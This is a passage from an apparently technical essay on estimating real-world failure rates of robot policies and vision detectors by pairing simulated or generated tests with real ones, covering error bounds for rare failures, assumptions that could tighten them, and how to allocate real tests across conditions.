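| Diffusion policy | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | 0.983 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulations reduced the width of the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Adding more simulations soon stops narrowing the interval because the 60 pairs limit how precisely the tester can estimate the correction. In a check with up to 50,000 simulations of π₀, the benefit had levelled off by 5,000.

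The last two rows differ only in whether the tests include a difficult starting position. Without it, the robot nearly always succeeds, and the simulator can't predict the few remaining failures. The differences then vary twice as much as the real scores, so the correction adds noise. The row without the difficult position is the most relevant of the three for safety testing, because a system that is ready for use should rarely fail.

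The experiments also do not fully meet the first condition. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the extra simulations used up to about 2,100 objects from another source. In the second row, the average simulated score was 0.820 for the paired objects and 0.772 for the extra ones. The formula therefore gives about 0.78 instead of the observed 0.825. The difference may be due to chance, but if the extra objects are harder to handle, running more simulations will not remove it.

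A tester can limit how much a poor simulator harms the estimate. SureSim has a cautious version that allots a quarter of the permitted error to an interval from real trials alone. Another option is the method of control variates, which multiplies the simulated scores by a factor fitted to the pairs of real and simulated scores. That factor should be near zero when the simulator is useless. But in tests by Badithela and colleagues, the published intervals for this method could become less reliable as the number of simulations grew.

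### Why rare failures still need many real tests

Let a be the generated failure rate under real conditions, and suppose the tester has run enough generated tests to know it almost exactly. Let b be the probability that the real test fails while its generated counterpart passes, and c the probability of the reverse. The real failure rate is

r = a + b − c ≤ a + b.

If n independent paired tests show no disagreement, the zero-failure bound applies to b, which can still be as high as about 3/n. The 95% upper bound on the real failure rate is then

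r ≤ a + 3/n.

With a generated rate of one in a million and 3,000 pairs, this gives a bound of 0.001001. The generator doesn't help here, since 3,000 real tests without a failure give a bound of 0.001 on their own. Lowering the bound to about one in 100,000 takes 300,000 pairs, however many images the tester generates.

A different formula can't remove this limit. Suppose two detectors have identical results on generated images, but the first never fails on real images, while the second fails on a fraction q of them, always where the generated counterpart passes. The second detector has a probability of (1 − q)ⁿ of completing n paired tests without a failure, and its results are then identical to the first detector's. If a method reports a bound below q from such results, it is wrong about the second detector with that probability. To keep this probability below 5%, the bound must be at least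 about 3/n.

The generator can still help when failures are common. If the generated failure rate is 0.02 and the real and generated results agree in all 3,000 pairs, with about 60 failures in each set, the upper bound on the real failure rate is 0.021. The real tests alone would give a bound of about 0.025.

### Assumptions that could lower the limit

To get a bound far below 3/n, the tester has to assume something about real failures that the paired tests haven't shown. For example, the tester could assume a limit on how much more common real failures are than generated ones, similar to the earlier limit on the density ratio. Results from night/rain, where failures are frequent enough to compare, might support this limit. But a ratio measured on rainy nights is weak evidence about clear days if real failures on those days have a different cause, such as low sun.

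Testers can also use a severity score to choose which real tests to run. Suppose real failures occur only in conditions whose generated severity score is among the highest 1%. If the tester draws all the real tests from that 1%, 3,000 tests without a failure give an overall bound of 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is a hundred times lower than random testing would give. This bound assumes that nothing fails in the other 99%, and checking that assumption with random real tests brings back the original limit.

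Testers could also assume that the differences between real and generated severity scores follow a bell curve, and use a few hundred pairs of scores to calculate the chance of a very large difference. Those pairs can show that the middle of the curve fits, but they contain almost no information about differences that occur once in a million tests.

The assumption I would find easiest to defend concerns how many real failures the generated tests catch.

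 If the detector fails on the generated counterpart of at least a fraction t of real failures, then a ≥ t·r, and so

r ≤ a/t.

To estimate t, the tester needs examples of real failures rather than a huge number of ordinary tests. Suppose a fleet's incident records contain 20 independent real failures, and the detector also fails on all 20 generated counterparts. The 95% lower bound on t is then 0.86, so a generated rate of one in a million implies a real rate of at most about 1.2 in a million. This bound holds only if the 20 incidents are a fair sample of all real failures. If nobody records the cases where the detector misses a pedestrian who then steps out of the way, the sample may leave out a whole kind of failure.

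*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a similar idea for language models that grade other models' answers. It includes the grader's rates of correct and false alarms in the estimate, and a stratified version lets those rates differ between regions. A generator's accuracy probably also differs between regions. For example, it may reproduce glare well but spray badly.

### Which regions need real tests most

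When the tester combines real and generated tests, the Neyman rule still applies, but with Var(Y − F) in place of Var(Y), the variance of the real failures. The real tests should therefore go where the generator is least informative. In a region where the real and generated tests disagree more often than the real tests fail, the tester should drop the generated results and use Var(Y). *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that using predictions only where they are informative can be more precise than using them everywhere.

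Suppose earlier paired tests gave the rates below. The last column shows how many real tests each region gets, in proportion to its operational share times the square root of the smaller of its two rates.

| Region | Operational share | Real failure rate | Disagreement rate | Share of real tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day/clear | 0.40 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 10% |
| Day/rain | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 9% |
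| Night/clear | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 20% |
| Night/rain | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 61% |

This allocation estimates the overall failure rate with slightly less than half the variance of an allocation that follows the operational shares. It would be a poor choice for supporting a claim about every region, because only 100 of 1,000 real tests would be on clear days, and 100 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate there.

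A tester can also use the results so far to choose each new test condition. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, varied the position of an object, the height of the table and the camera's viewpoint. After each real trial, a statistical model predicted the robot's score in every untested combination, and the method chose the next trial to be as informative as possible. In an evaluation based on 2,331 real trials over three tasks, the method typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100 compared with random choice.

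Choosing trials this way breaks SureSim's second condition, because the tested conditions are no longer a random sample. The tester can correct for this by giving every condition some chance of a real test, recording that chance, and weighting each difference Y − F by its inverse, as in importance sampling. Badithela and colleagues suggest, as future work, directing real trials towards regions with large differences. The method in *Prediction-Powered E-Values* also lets the tester improve both the predictor and the selection rule during testing.

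WorldFailBench suggests that real tests are also worth running where a small change in the scene could turn success into failure. The world models it tested were poor at locating these changes, so a tester shouldn't rely on generated results alone to find them. Engineers' knowledge of the camera, or past incidents, may be a better guide.

Conditions that the generator can't reproduce need their own real tests. If they make up 1% of operation, as in the earlier example, 300 tests in those conditions without a failure would reduce their possible contribution to the overall failure rate from 0.01 to 0.0001. The same 300 tests on clear days would reduce the possible overall failure rate far less.
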